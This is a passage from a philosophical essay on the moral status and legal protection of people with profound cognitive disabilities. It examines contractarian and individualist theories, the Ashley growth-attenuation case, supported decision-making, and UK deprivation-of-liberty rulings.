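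Limongi also appeals to Hume's theory that we sympathise with other people by coming to share their feelings when we see the signs of them. She infers that any feeling creature living among us must make us feel its resentment to some degree, so nobody fits Hume's description. This seems too generous to Hume. A creature makes us feel the *effects* of its resentment by acting on it, and we can sympathise with a beaten dog that does nothing. If sympathy were enough, Hume would have had to bring animals under justice too, and as Limongi recognises, he seems content to leave them out.

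Her reading helps groups whose weakness other people had exaggerated. Women, Native Americans and slaves could fight back, as Will did when Baxter chased him. *Hume on Resentment* takes the passage to describe a possible class of slaves whose interests the rule-makers may ignore, but real slaveholders never had slaves that harmless. Edith's weakness, however, is real. Hope suggests that Hume ruled out such a large imbalance between human beings by writing of a separate "species". Jacqueline Taylor holds that human beings can make their resentment felt "except in extreme cases", and Edith's is presumably one of those.

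In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, Barry also suggests treating the theory as an account of when moral limits actually restrain people, rather than as a theory of justice. Read this way, it explains a good deal, including how victors have treated the defeated, how European settlers nearly exterminated the native peoples of North America and Australia, and how humans treat animals. It is much less attractive as an account of what the weak are owed. Barry notes that human beings could be the weaker species if one with better technology arrived. Few people would accept that, as long as the newcomers were gentle, they could take everything we had without doing us an injustice.

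Ridge (2011) raises a different objection in *Hume, The Circumstances of Justice, and Paternalism*, arguing that Hume's best reply to his critics commits him to an "odious form of paternalism". Hume's creatures can reason, but if kindness is the only limit on what we may do to them, we may run their lives for their own good and they have no right to refuse. A defender of Hume could reply that the creatures may not mind depending on us, and so would not feel wronged, but Hume's wording suggests that they do feel resentment and cannot act on it. The objection has less force in Edith's case, since somebody has to make most decisions for her anyway.

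Kindness may not be enough to protect a person with profound cognitive disabilities. Zagorac argues that we feel humanity, in Hume's sense, toward everyone, but that it moves us to act mainly for people close to us. In 2011 the BBC secretly filmed staff at Winterbourne View, a private hospital near Bristol for people with learning disabilities, slapping, kicking and taunting patients. Terry Bryan, a senior nurse, had already complained to the managers and the regulator, but neither had stopped the abuse. Bryan's compassion did the patients little good until there was a film that the police could use. Six of the staff went to prison under laws that protected the patients whether or not anyone felt sorry for them.

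### Gauthier's bargain

Hume excludes his creatures because they cannot hurt us. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier reaches a similar result in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) by considering who can benefit us. He thinks it is rational to accept moral limits on one's actions only if one can expect to gain from a practice of accepting them, as business partners gain from keeping their agreements.

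Suppose two farmers can each grow ten sacks of wheat alone, and thirty between them if they work together. Cooperation gives them ten extra sacks. Neither could produce the extra without the other, so each can begin by claiming all of it, which would give him twenty sacks in total. Gauthier's rule for dividing the gain compares what each person gives up with the most he could have gained, and makes the largest of these proportions as small as possible. If each farmer takes fifteen sacks, each gives up half of his possible gain:

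(20 − 15) / (20 − 10) = 1/2

Any other division of the thirty sacks would make one of them give up more than half.

If Edith joins the farmers, they still have only ten extra sacks, so by Gauthier's rule she can claim none of them. Feeding her might take five sacks a year, so the farmers do better if they make their agreement without her. Gauthier accepts this consequence. He says that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality tied to mutual benefit.

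Gauthier's rule that nobody may improve his own position by making someone else's worse does not protect Edith, even though Frank hurt her to get a quiet night. Gauthier thinks people have reason to follow the rule only towards those with whom they expect to cooperate. Her brother's love does not protect her either, because the parties to Gauthier's bargain take no interest in one another's welfare. He assumes this partly to stop people from exploiting each other's affections. Otherwise, a mother who could not bear to see her son go hungry would be easy to take advantage of in bargaining.

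Gauthier can say that his theory covers only the part of morality that a purely self-interested person would have reason to accept, and that sympathy covers the rest. Edith's protection would then depend on other people's sympathy, as it does on Hume's account.

### Can a contract include her?

Nussbaum thinks that contract theorists confuse the question of who chooses a society's basic rules with the question of whom the rules are for. *Valorizing Dependence* (Harms 2018) summarises her description, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), of the people these theorists imagine making the contract. They are free, roughly equal in power and resources, and independent, which means that nobody dominates them and they do not depend one-sidedly on anyone else. Edith could not help to draft the rules, but neither could a newborn, and few people think this excludes newborns from the protection of laws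 against murder.

Nussbaum rejects the idea that justice must be mutually beneficial. She holds that every citizen is entitled to a minimum of certain central goods, including life, bodily integrity, play and relationships with others, because human beings have a dignity that does not depend on being productive. This gives Edith a claim in her own right, which continues after her brother dies. It also raises the question of what dignity depends on. Nussbaum does not think that being biologically human is enough, since she doubts that someone in a permanent vegetative state is still living a human life. She includes people like Edith partly because they have the capacity to enjoy things and respond to others.

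Harms, who is disabled, objects to picturing citizens as independent. He calls independence a fiction and argues that disabled and non-disabled people all depend on others, to different degrees. He is right that nobody is entirely self-supporting, but Gauthier's farmers have something to bargain about because they depend on each other. Edith's difficulty is that her dependence on them is one-sided.

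Some contract theorists have tried to widen the contract. Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that critics of reciprocity understand it too narrowly. A return for what one has received should be fitting and proportionate, but need not be equal in value. A person who can do very little may make a fitting return by doing what they can. Everyone also needed care as a child and may need it again, so people who want their society to last have good reason to provide it.

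This brings in many disabled people whom Gauthier's farmers would leave out, but it is less clear that it brings in Edith. She smiles at people who are kind to her, and they may value this more than money, but she does not do it to repay them. An appeal to everyone's future needs has a problem familiar from insurance. A healthy man of forty may have a stroke tomorrow, so he wants good treatment for people who have had strokes. But he already knows that he was not born with a profound disability. If he cares only about his own prospects, he can support a scheme that excludes conditions present from birth.

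Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis proposed, also in 2005, to base the contract on trust instead of bargaining. In their view, people build up trust by dealing with one another, rather than first working out what each can contribute and then agreeing on terms. Disabled people can take part in this even if they could not negotiate well. A society that abandons its least useful members also gives everyone else a reason to wonder whether they will be next. Edith seems to trust the people whose voices calm her, and Frank has betrayed that trust.

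If Edith could be harmed freely, other people would have a real worry about who would be next. That worry would give a society reason to protect her even if nothing that happened to her mattered in itself, but it would disappear if everyone felt sure that no one else would lose protection.

Christopher Morris and Peter Carruthers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status discusses, face the same difficulty. They argue that people may reasonably refuse an agreement that does not adequately protect those they care about, including people with severe cognitive impairments. Edith's brother would never sign an agreement that left her at Frank's mercy. But the entry reports a dispute about whether such considerations can give anyone a reason to protect her for her own sake. Once her brother died, nobody would be left to refuse on her behalf. A rule covering every human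 being might still protect her, because it would be simpler and safer than requiring officials to find out who had someone to refuse for them. But her protection would then rest on administrative convenience, which does not seem to explain why breaking her arm was wrong.

### What impartial Martians would think

McMahan rejects the idea that Edith's protection depends on anyone's interests but her own. He calls his view moral individualism. In a passage quoted in Delon's *Against Moral Intrinsicalism* (2015), McMahan says we should decide how an individual may be treated by looking at that individual's own characteristics, not the groups he belongs to.

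The view relies on the difference between the reason everyone has not to kill a child and the further reason the child's parent has. Philosophers call the first kind of reason agent-neutral and the second agent-relative. McMahan holds that moral status is a source of agent-neutral reasons, and that only intrinsic properties can confer it.

He separates the two by imagining morally sensitive Martians who have no ties to anyone on Earth. They would not care that Edith belonged to our species or was somebody's sister, so anything they thought they owed her would depend on her own nature. They would still object to what Frank did, because they would see a conscious being in pain, and her pain would be the same after the funeral. They might even think he had harmed her more than he would have harmed Ann, since Edith cannot understand why her arm hurts or that it will get better.

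On this view, dependence neither raises nor lowers a being's status. Stephen Hawking needed nursing day and night for more than thirty years, but McMahan's Martians would give him the same status as a physicist who needed no care. A fox needs nobody's care, but they would not rank it above either physicist. If they rank Edith below Hawking in some respects, it will be because of what she can think and feel, not because she needs care.

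They may well place her below him. According to McMahan, we owe animals roughly what these Martians would owe people with severe cognitive disabilities whose capacities are similar to the animals'. This step has caused the most anger.

1. Only intrinsic properties can give a being moral status.
2. The relevant intrinsic properties are psychological capacities, such as being able to feel, remember or plan.
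3. Some animals have psychological capacities at least as great as those of some human beings.
4. So those animals have at least as high a status as those human beings.

Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975), had used a similar comparison to argue against experiments on animals. He asked whether the experimenter would use an orphaned human infant instead. He specified an orphan so that parents' feelings would not affect the answer, and the death of Edith's brother serves a similar purpose here. Singer thinks an experimenter who refuses is showing a prejudice in favour of his own species, since an adult ape or dog may be more aware of what is happening to it than the infant is.

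Both philosophers want people to treat animals much better, and neither thinks that anyone may treat Edith as farmers now treat pigs. But McMahan thinks that to be consistent, we will have to give pigs a higher moral status than we do now and people like Edith a lower one. On his account, killing any person, meaning a being with a sufficiently developed mind, is equally wrong, other things being equal. How wrong it is to kill a being below that level depends on how strong an interest it has in going on living. That interest depends on how good its future would be and how closely its present mind is connected to its future mind through memories, plans and expectations. Edith enjoys her days but does not plan for them, so her interest in the years ahead would be weaker than Hawking's. Killing her would be seriously wrong, but in itself less wrong than killing him.

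Most people find this very hard to believe. English law does not accept it either, since a care worker who smothered Edith would be guilty of murder just as if he had smothered Ann. Anyone who wants to keep both moral individualism and the ordinary view of murder must find something in Edith that makes her the equal of other human beings. Ebert (2016), in *The Wrongness of Killing*, proposes the capacity for consciousness, which he holds a being either has or lacks, however clever it is. On his view, killing a profoundly disabled person is therefore wrong for the same reason as killing anyone else. But many animals are conscious too, and he concludes that killing one of them is not normally easier to justify than killing a human being. People who cannot accept McMahan's view of Edith may find this conclusion equally hard to accept.

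Another proposal is that Edith has the moral status of beings who can reason, even though she cannot, because she belongs to a kind whose members normally can. This would distinguish her from every pig. But it makes her status depend on what other human beings can do. If most pigs became able to reason, it would be strange to think that a pig who still could not should gain the same status as the rest.

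### Some mother's child

The philosopher Eva Kittay has a daughter, Sesha, who cannot speak, needs help with everything and loves music. Kittay has spent much of her career arguing against comparing people with profound cognitive disabilities to animals, sometimes with Singer and McMahan present, as at a 2008 conference at Stony Brook in New York.

Part of Kittay's complaint is that philosophers have compared disabled people with dogs and pigs without knowing any disabled people like this, and so have missed a great deal about them. Her daughter Sesha gives and receives affection in ways that a list of cognitive skills does not capture. This is a good reason for philosophers to be careful in what they say about particular people, but it does not defeat McMahan's general argument. He can reply that his claim is about any human being whose abilities really are no greater than a dog's, and that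 there probably are some.

Kittay also fears the effects of such comparisons. From the 1950s until about 1970, researchers at the Willowbrook State School in New York deliberately gave hepatitis to children with cognitive disabilities in order to study the disease. They had the parents' signatures and argued that most of the children would have caught it there anyway, which was probably true, but only because the school was so crowded and dirty. Singer's question to the experimenter was therefore less hypothetical than it sounds. He and McMahan would condemn these experiments, and the fact that someone may misuse a conclusion does not make it false. Still, Kittay has reason to ask why philosophers who want to help pigs should do so by reopening the question of whether people like her daughter count morally.

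Kittay's deepest disagreement with them is about intrinsic properties. In *Love's Labor* (1999) she bases equality on a fact about everyone's history, that each of us is "some mother's child". A mother, in her sense, is whoever raises a child, whether or not that person is a woman or a relative. Nobody survives infancy without this care, and whoever gives it treats the child as worth the trouble. Kittay thinks this gives the child a claim on everyone else. Treating the child as worthless also means treating the care she received as worthless, although everyone alive has needed such care.

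Kittay thinks Edith has a claim to equal treatment because she once needed someone to keep her alive and someone did. Edith's dependence is therefore central to what Kittay thinks she is owed, whereas McMahan thinks it makes no difference.

McMahan replies with his distinction between the two kinds of reason. Being Edith's mother gives her mother special and perhaps very strong reasons to protect her, but it cannot give those reasons to Frank or a Martian, since neither is her mother. Frank may have a duty not to upset Edith's family, but he would owe that duty to them rather than to Edith. A dog also has a mother and may well have an owner who loves it, so having such relationships does not distinguish Edith from a dog.

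Kittay answers that a parent's relationship with a child always requires something of other people too. A mother has to keep her child alive and also help her find a place among others, and she cannot do the second if they refuse to regard the child as one of them. Kittay adds that parenthood is a role with duties, so a parent cannot take it up or drop it as an owner might a fondness for a pet.

This is partly right. If Ann promises to drive Ben to hospital, the promise binds only Ann, but it gives everyone else a reason not to let down her tyres. Special relationships can therefore create reasons for outsiders, and McMahan would be wrong to think they never do. But anyone who let down the tyres would wrong Ann or Ben because of what they were already owed as people. Similarly, Frank owes it to Edith's mother not to undo her work, and it remains unclear why he should also owe it to Edith.

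Kittay has also compared belonging to the human species to belonging to a family. Critics reply that a white racist could say the same about belonging to his race. She rejects the parallel, and people may indeed love their own children best without resembling racists. But while a father's love for his son lets him spend more on the boy's birthday than on a stranger's, it does not let him break the stranger's arm. If belonging to the human species works like this, it can explain why human beings should do more for Edith than for a pig, but not why harming a pig should matter less in itself.

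### The week after the funeral

Kittay can explain why Edith's claim would survive her brother's death, if having been cared for in the past is enough to give her that claim. Someone must have looked after Edith for forty years, or she would not be alive, so her claim would never have depended on her brother's Sunday visits.

We can still imagine someone whom nobody ever cared for in Kittay's sense. Suppose staff who despised Edith had fed her from birth because they were paid to. Kittay could say, surely rightly, that they ought to have cared for her, and that anyone born so helpless is entitled to be somebody's child. But if Edith was entitled to their care before she received any, she must already have mattered, and her claim cannot have come from that care.

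Several philosophers try to avoid this problem by appealing to relationships a person *could* have. Elizabeth Anderson, whom Delon quotes, has people with severe Alzheimer's disease in mind when she writes that whether a being counts morally depends deeply on "the kind of relations they can have with us". Jaworska and Tannenbaum argued in 2014 that a baby has a higher status than a dog with a similar mind because the baby can take part in a relationship in which an adult raises it to be a person. A girl whose father teaches her to wave goodbye is beginning, with his help, to do something she will later do by herself, whereas a dog that learns to lift a paw is not. In their view, the baby only needs to be capable of such a relationship, even if nobody is actually raising it.

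Accounts of this kind protect even a person whom nobody loves. They may fit Edith less well than the baby, because nobody now expects her to become an independent adult, but a carer can still sing with her and wait for her to join in. They are also closer to McMahan's view than they first appear, because the capacity for relationships that they rely on seems intrinsic. An exact duplicate of Edith who lived alone on an island would be just as able to respond to a voice if she heard one. Delon himself holds that some relational properties do affect status, and he argues this from the vulnerability of animals that people keep.

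Edith's pain still seems to explain what is wrong with breaking her arm better than any of these relationships do. She feels it whether or not anyone visits, and it matters even to a Martian. But her pain does not explain why Frank's act seems worse than the same injury from a drunk who wandered in off the street. The difference, as with Carl and the passing thug, is that Frank also betrayed someone who relied on him.

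English law treats the two points separately. Breaking Edith's arm is the same offence whether Frank or the drunk does it, and it would be the same offence if the arm were Ann's. But under section 44 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, Frank commits a further offence if he ill-treats or wilfully neglects someone in his care who lacks the capacity to make decisions. The drunk cannot commit that offence against Edith, because she does not depend on him. Both offences apply whether or not Edith has a brother, although without one she may have to rely on someone like Terry Bryan to report them.

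## Disabled people in the care of others: who may decide for them

Frank had no right to break Edith's arm, but somebody has to decide what she eats, when she goes to bed and whether she has an operation. The people who feed and wash her seem a natural choice because they know her best, but many of these decisions also make their work easier or harder. A case in Seattle shows how hard it can be to tell whose interests a decision serves.

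### Ashley

In 2004 doctors at a children's hospital in Seattle agreed to stop a six-year-old girl called Ashley from growing to adult size. Gunther and Diekema (2006) described her condition and defended the treatment in *Attenuating Growth in Children With Profound Developmental Disability*. Ashley had a lasting brain disorder of unknown cause. She could not sit up, walk or speak, and was fed through a stomach tube. She smiled and made sounds when people showed her affection. Her specialists agreed that her mind would stay like an infant's.

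Ashley had started puberty early and was growing fast. Her parents had looked after her at home since birth, and they feared that she would become too heavy for them and that strangers would have to take over. Doctors put oestrogen patches on her skin, because high doses of oestrogen slow growth and make the growing ends of the bones close early. According to Disability Scoop's *Stunting Growth 'Ethically Acceptable' For Some With Disabilities, Group Says*, doctors had expected her to reach 5 feet 4 inches, and the treatment limited her to about 4 feet 6 inches.

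Before the hormone treatment began, a surgeon removed Ashley's womb, partly because the oestrogen would have made it bleed. He also removed her breast buds, the tissue from which breasts grow. Gunther and Diekema's article does not mention the breast bud removal, but Washington Protection & Advocacy System's *Investigative Report Regarding the "Ashley Treatment"* (2007) describes it and the reasons her parents gave on a blog in January 2007. They said they wanted to relieve Ashley's discomfort and boredom, not to make their own work easier. They argued that if she were smaller, she would be more comfortable lying down and could join in more meals and car trips, and that without a womb or breasts she would avoid period pain and some cancers. They also wrote that she could not become pregnant if someone raped her, and that large breasts might "sexualize" her to a carer.

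### Easier care as a benefit to her

Gunther and Diekema accept that a smaller body helps the carers first, but argue that the child benefits as a result. People will move a light child more often, which gives her more company and fewer medical complications. They can carry her in their arms instead of using a hoist, and her parents may be able to keep her at home for longer. Tall people tend to earn more and find partners more easily, but Gunther and Diekema argue that Ashley would lose nothing by being short because she would never have a job or a romance. The main medical risk was blood clots, and they thought this risk no worse than that from other hormones that disabled girls often take.

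Much of this was a prediction, since doctors had previously used the hormones mainly on tall teenage girls. Jeffrey Brosco and Chris Feudtner, two doctors who opposed the treatment in the same issue of the journal, questioned whether it would make Ashley easier to care for at home, according to Relias Media's *Hysterectomy and growth attenuation*. They also argued in their editorial that such parents need more money for help at home, "not more medication", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Parents defend decision to keep disabled girl small*. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities still takes this view, calling the treatment "an inappropriate medical solution for a societal problem" in its May 2026 statement, *Growth Attenuation*.

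The objection is that the doctors altered Ashley's body to make her easier to care for, when other people could have changed her care instead. Her parents could fairly answer that they did not control the budget for home helpers, and that she was growing while others argued about it. Parents often have to protect a child in ways that would be unnecessary if others behaved better, for instance by moving a bullied boy to another school. Unlike a change of school, though, the loss of ten inches from Ashley's height is permanent.

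The reasons for the three procedures are not equally good. Ashley has to be lifted every day, so the hormones had a plausible benefit for her. Removing the womb spared her periods, but doctors could have controlled those with injections. The breast surgery has the weakest defence, at least as a way to prevent abuse. Men also abuse children who have no breasts, and the abuser is the one who should be restrained. Preventing pregnancy does not prevent rape either, and may hide it. In 2018, staff at a nursing home in Phoenix did not learn that a severely disabled patient had been raped until she gave birth.

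### A child who will make his own decisions

The same reasons would clearly not justify treating a child who is expected to become independent and will walk by the age of twelve. The treatment would leave him short for life to make lifting him easier for a few years.

A harder case is Leo, a six-year-old paralysed from the neck down in a car crash. His mind is unharmed, and he will probably study, work and live in his own flat, but someone will have to lift him every day for the rest of his life. Almost everything Gunther and Diekema say about lifting applies to Leo. If he were lighter, people would move him more often, he would go on more outings, and his parents could care for him for longer. But hardly anyone would let them stunt his growth at six. He may care how tall he is, and when he grows up he can decide for himself what to give up to make lifting easier.

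So the need for lifting does not justify the treatment by itself. The case for treating Ashley also depends on the claim that she will never have a view about her height. If true, this answers the objection that she might grow up to resent what her parents did, but it is not a reason to operate. Ashley eats through a tube and will never need to chew, but that would not entitle a dentist to remove her healthy teeth to save others from brushing them. Parents who want to change such a child's body permanently still have to show that the change does her enough good and that no milder option would be enough.

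It seems that Ashley's parents needed strong reasons to alter her body, and that their reasons for the hormones came closer to being strong enough than their reasons for the breast surgery. This is more plausible than the broader view that everybody has a claim to an intact body, whether or not they can value it. The broader view would explain why the teeth should stay, but it would also count against removing a healthy appendix during another operation, which many people would allow if it spared a child later trouble.

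### The missing court order

The parents put their plan to the hospital's ethics committee, which thought it would improve Ashley's life. The committee also told them to get a court to review the sterilisation. The parents' lawyer wrote that they did not need a court order, because sterilising Ashley was not the sole purpose of the treatment. The surgeon mistook the lawyer's letter for the court review, checked with the hospital's medical director and went ahead.

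In 2007 the Washington Protection & Advocacy System, a watchdog that federal law authorises to investigate the abuse of disabled people, found that the hospital had broken state law. The state's Supreme Court had held in *In re Hayes* that parents cannot consent to the sterilisation of a disabled child. A judge must hold a hearing, with the child represented by someone who has no stake in the outcome. The law presumes heavily against sterilisation, and whoever wants it must prove, among other things, that the child is likely to have sex that could lead to pregnancy, that every less drastic form of contraception has failed or would not work, and that the chosen method is the least invasive. The judges thought that even a sixteen-year-old's development was too uncertain for anyone to prove much of this.

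In a later case, the court-appointed representative of a disabled girl agreed with her parents and did not question their witnesses. An appeal court called this a "meaningless gesture" and said the trial judge should have found the girl a lawyer who would argue for her.

The watchdog was not a court, and no judge ever ruled on Ashley's treatment. The parents' lawyer's argument had some merit, since the *Hayes* test is about contraception and fits a girl with Ashley's needs badly, but it was an argument to put to a judge. Gunther and Diekema saw no conflict between the parents' interests and Ashley's, and they may have been right. The parents, the doctors and the committee all heard the case for the treatment, but nobody had the job of arguing against it on Ashley's behalf. The hospital agreed to stop sterilising disabled patients or limiting their growth without a court order, and to put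 a disability rights advocate on its ethics committee.

### Guardians and supporters

Ashley's parents could decide most things for her because she was a child. When a disabled person grows up, the parents' authority normally ends, and a court may appoint a guardian. Some guardians control one matter, such as money, and others control almost everything, including where the person lives and whom she sees. Lawyers call a guardian's decision a *substituted* decision. The guardian may have to choose what is best for the person, or what she would have chosen if she could.

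In a *supported* decision, the disabled person chooses and other people help her choose. They might explain a lease in plain words, give her more time, or work out what she means when she points at a picture. The case of Jenny Hatch, a Virginia woman with Down's syndrome, made the idea well known in the United States. She wanted to live with two friends who employed her in their shop. Her mother and stepfather asked a court to make them her guardians, and during the case she had to live in group homes. In 2013 the judge appointed the friends instead, for one year only, and told them to help her learn to make her own decisions.

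Hatch could say where she wanted to live and only needed people to act on it. Many adults under guardianship are probably like her. But support can turn into control without anyone noticing. A supporter who describes one flat cheerfully and another gloomily may in effect make the choice himself, and nobody will ask him to justify it because the decision is officially the disabled person's.

### Article 12

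The United Nations adopted its Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and states must give them the support they need to exercise it. Legal capacity is the standing to hold and use rights, for instance by signing a lease or refusing an operation. Mental capacity, the ability to make decisions, differs from person to person and can change within a day.

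In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the treaty concluded that states may not take away anyone's legal capacity because of poor mental capacity. It told them to abolish substituted decision-making, and said that offering support alongside guardianship was not enough. One of its reasons was that tests of mental capacity single out disabled people. If a man with a learning disability wants to marry someone he met last week, a social worker may examine his reasoning, but nobody does this to a man without a disability. Where supporters cannot discover what a person wants even after serious efforts, the committee says they should follow the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences rather than her best interests.

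But some people express no will at all, or none about the decision at hand. Edith's carers can tell which music she likes, but if she needs a new heart valve, nothing she has ever done shows whether she would accept months of pain for ten more years of life. A Massachusetts court faced this problem in 1977 in the case of Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with a profound cognitive disability and leukaemia. It asked what he would choose if he were competent, while taking into account that he was not. The judges decided that he would refuse chemotherapy, because he would suffer without understanding why. Their decision may have been humane, but they can hardly have reached it by interpreting his will.

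Defenders of the committee can reply that the wording affects how people behave. Someone told to find out what Edith wants will spend time with her and notice what frightens her, while someone told to do what is best may consult only his own opinions. This is a good argument for making wishes central, but it does not show that there is always a wish to find. If a surgeon and a brother decide about the valve and record that they were supporting Edith's decision, they have still made the decision themselves, and the record will make it harder to hold them to account. Colombia abolished guardianship for adults in 2019, but its law still lets a judge appoint someone to act for a person who cannot express her will by any means. When Australia ratified the convention, it declared that it understood Article 12 to allow substituted decisions as a last resort.

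A best-interests test can also take account of what someone wants. In 2015 an English hospital asked a court for permission to amputate the infected foot of a man of 73, who would probably die without the operation. He had a long-standing mental illness, and the judge found that he could not weigh up the decision. But the judge visited him, listened to his fierce objections, and ruled that forcing the operation on him would not be in his best interests. The committee would presumably have agreed with this result, although it rejects the best-interests test.

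### The gilded cage

A carer who controls where someone lives has great power over her, and may not think of that control as confinement. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states deprive people of liberty only for certain reasons and under a legal procedure, and gives detained people the right to challenge their detention in court. These safeguards protect a disabled person only if the law counts her situation as a deprivation of liberty.

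In the 1990s, doctors at Bournewood Hospital in Surrey kept an autistic man away from the carers who wanted him home. The hospital treated him as an informal patient because he did not try to leave. Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (2026) recounts that the European Court of Human Rights found in 2004 that the staff had complete control over him and that he had no effective way to challenge his detention. Britain responded with a system of independent checks for people in hospitals and care homes.

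The UK Supreme Court had to decide how far such protection reached in *P v Cheshire West and Chester Council* (2014), a case about three people living in much more comfortable places. Disability Rights UK's *P v Cheshire West and Chester Council* describes two of them. One was a young woman, known as MIG, who lived with a foster mother and had never tried to leave, though her carers would have stopped her if she had. The other was a man with cerebral palsy and Down's syndrome who needed care day and night. The third person, MIG's sister, lived in a small residential home.

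The court held that all three were deprived of their liberty. Its test, which lawyers came to call the "acid test", was whether a person was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. The same test applied to everyone, disabled or not. Lady Hale wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage", the Law Gazette reported. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014), it made no difference whether the person objected, how normal the home was, or why the carers restricted her.

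Lady Hale did not think that the foster mother had done anything wrong. A deprivation of liberty can be lawful and kind, and it may be the only way to keep someone alive. But she held that even the best arrangements need an independent check, because the person living under them can do little if the arrangements change. Her concern is close to the worry about domination, which also applies to a slave with a gentle master.

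Councils could not keep up with the checks. The Solicitors Journal reports that applications in England rose from 13,715 in the year before the ruling took hold to 137,540 in the next, and to about 300,000 a year by 2022–23, with more than 120,000 people waiting. Assessors spent time on people living contentedly at home as well as people fighting to get out.

### The 2026 ruling

In 2025 the Supreme Court heard a challenge to the acid test. Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to tell carers that someone who lacked the mental capacity to choose where to live could still consent to where she lived by showing that she was happy with it. On 2 June 2026 all seven judges, including Lord Hodge, who had dissented in *Cheshire West* in 2014, agreed that he could, and overruled that decision.

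The UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) lists six errors in the earlier decision. Judges must now consider a person's whole situation, including how long the restrictions last, how carers impose them, what they are for, how normal the home is and whether the person objects. Two of these errors bear most on dependence. The acid test did not distinguish limits that come from someone's own condition from limits that other people impose. It also treated everyone without legal capacity as unable to give "valid consent", although a person may understand her surroundings well enough to show whether she is happy there.

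The first of these points is partly right. A man in bed with a broken leg is not a prisoner just because he cannot get up. But a prisoner who breaks his leg is still a prisoner, because the guards would stop his friends from carrying him out. Edith cannot walk, so we learn little about whether she is held in the care home from her staying there. We would learn more by asking whether the staff would stop her brother if he came to take her away for good.

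It seems respectful to take a disabled person's contentment seriously when judging whether they consent, much as the UN committee would want. The judges also said that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt, and *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, from Mental Capacity Law and Policy, quotes their warning that it can be hard to tell whether someone agrees. But Edith's contentment now helps to decide whether anyone from outside has to check on her, and the people who report that she is content may be the ones who would be checked. Hobbes thought that a captive who stayed with his master had agreed to obey him. The court asks for more than that, but someone who has never lived anywhere else may seem content because she cannot imagine another life.

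Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, thinks it arguably breaches Magna Carta's guarantee that nobody may be detained except by the law of the land. Supporters can answer that a check which arrives a year late protects nobody, and that assessors will now have time for people who are desperate to leave. These are serious points, but quicker and simpler checks might have solved both problems without removing anyone's right to a check.

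Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* describes an early English decision about a man of 25 with severe learning disabilities and autism, whose carers watched him continuously, limited his trips outside and sometimes physically redirected him. The judge did not find that the man understood enough to consent, but still held that he was not deprived of his liberty, because the restrictions protected him and his life was fairly normal for someone with his needs. In 2014 the comparison was instead with a person who had no disability. Comparing a disabled man with other people who need the same care makes it much harder to notice that all of them may be confined.

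The regulator, the Care Quality Commission, advises in its *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* that after the ruling carers must still act in a person's best interests, and that "valid consent" to living somewhere is not consent to treatment. Northern Ireland, where the case began, was slow to produce decisions under the new approach. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) reported the first on 29 October, and explained that the safeguards there already cover more kinds of placement, so fewer disputes reach a court.

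### Help without obedience

Some disabled people have objected more to carers being in charge at all than to the checks on those carers. Ed Roberts had polio at fourteen and needed an iron lung to breathe for much of the day. When he enrolled at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1962, he had to live in the campus hospital. He and other disabled students found that with paid attendants they could live where they liked, and in 1972 they helped found the Center for Independent Living in Berkeley. Disabled people ran it and helped others find attendants they could hire, train and dismiss themselves.

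The movement that grew from such centres measures independence by how much people decide for themselves, not by how much they can do alone. Gerben DeJong, who studied it in the 1970s, compared a person who dresses in fifteen minutes with help and goes to work with one who takes two hours to dress alone and then stays at home. He thought the first person was more independent. That person needs an attendant every morning, but decides when the attendant comes and what to wear, and can replace an attendant who forbids them to go out.

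The movement separates needing help from being subject to the helper's will, much as a second insulin supplier would for Ben. This is why money matters so much in these disputes. If a council pays the disabled person instead of a care agency, she chooses the staff and the hours rather than the agency, even though her physical needs are the same.

Edith could not hire or dismiss anyone. Her brother could do it for her, but the carers would then answer to him, and he might prefer a cheap agency to a kind one. The distinction still helps her a little, because even if somebody has to decide for Edith, it need not be the person who washes her, and a third person can check whether the decisions are good.

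### When need could justify control

Edith's needs seem to give other people some authority over her. If that authority comes from their duty to look after her, as Locke thought parents' authority did, four conditions limit it.

Someone else may decide for a disabled person only if she cannot make the particular decision herself, even with help. Under the statutory test that the Supreme Court describes, this means that an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, remember or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. Edith may fail this test for a decision about her heart valve and still be able to choose between two songs. Ben passes it for every decision, so Carl may not decide for him even when Carl knows better. Leo needs far more help than Ben, but he will also pass the test as an adult.

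The decision must also benefit the disabled person. Carers may consider their own convenience only to the extent that it benefits that person, as it might when a father can still lift his daughter into the car. A guardian who moves his sister to a cheaper home to protect his inheritance fails this condition.

Among the options that would meet the need, carers should choose the one that restricts the person least. This condition counts against Ashley's surgery more than the second does, because even if the surgery benefited her, injections, hoists and paid help might have provided the same benefit. It also counts against locking someone in when somebody could go for a walk with them. If a poor council can't afford staff for the walk, the locked door may be the best it can do for now. But this excuse lapses once the council can pay for staff, while an irreversible change would remain, which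 is one reason to be much more cautious about such changes.

The last condition is review by someone who gains nothing from the decision. Control that was once right can become wrong, and even loving carers are badly placed to notice. In AR's case, the judge welcomed the council's offer to pay for an independent advocate for twelve months but did not order a further hearing. If AR becomes unhappy after the advocate's term ends, someone will have to notice and go back to court for him.

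Courts can review an operation or a move, but most of the control over Edith is in smaller matters. Suppose her care home puts her to bed at seven because the evening staff leave at eight. She is not tired, and lies awake in the dark for three hours. The home will record that she went to bed without objecting, and she cannot tell anyone that she lay awake. Somebody who does not work there would have to visit in the evening to find out.

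## Domesticated animals: bred to depend, owned by law

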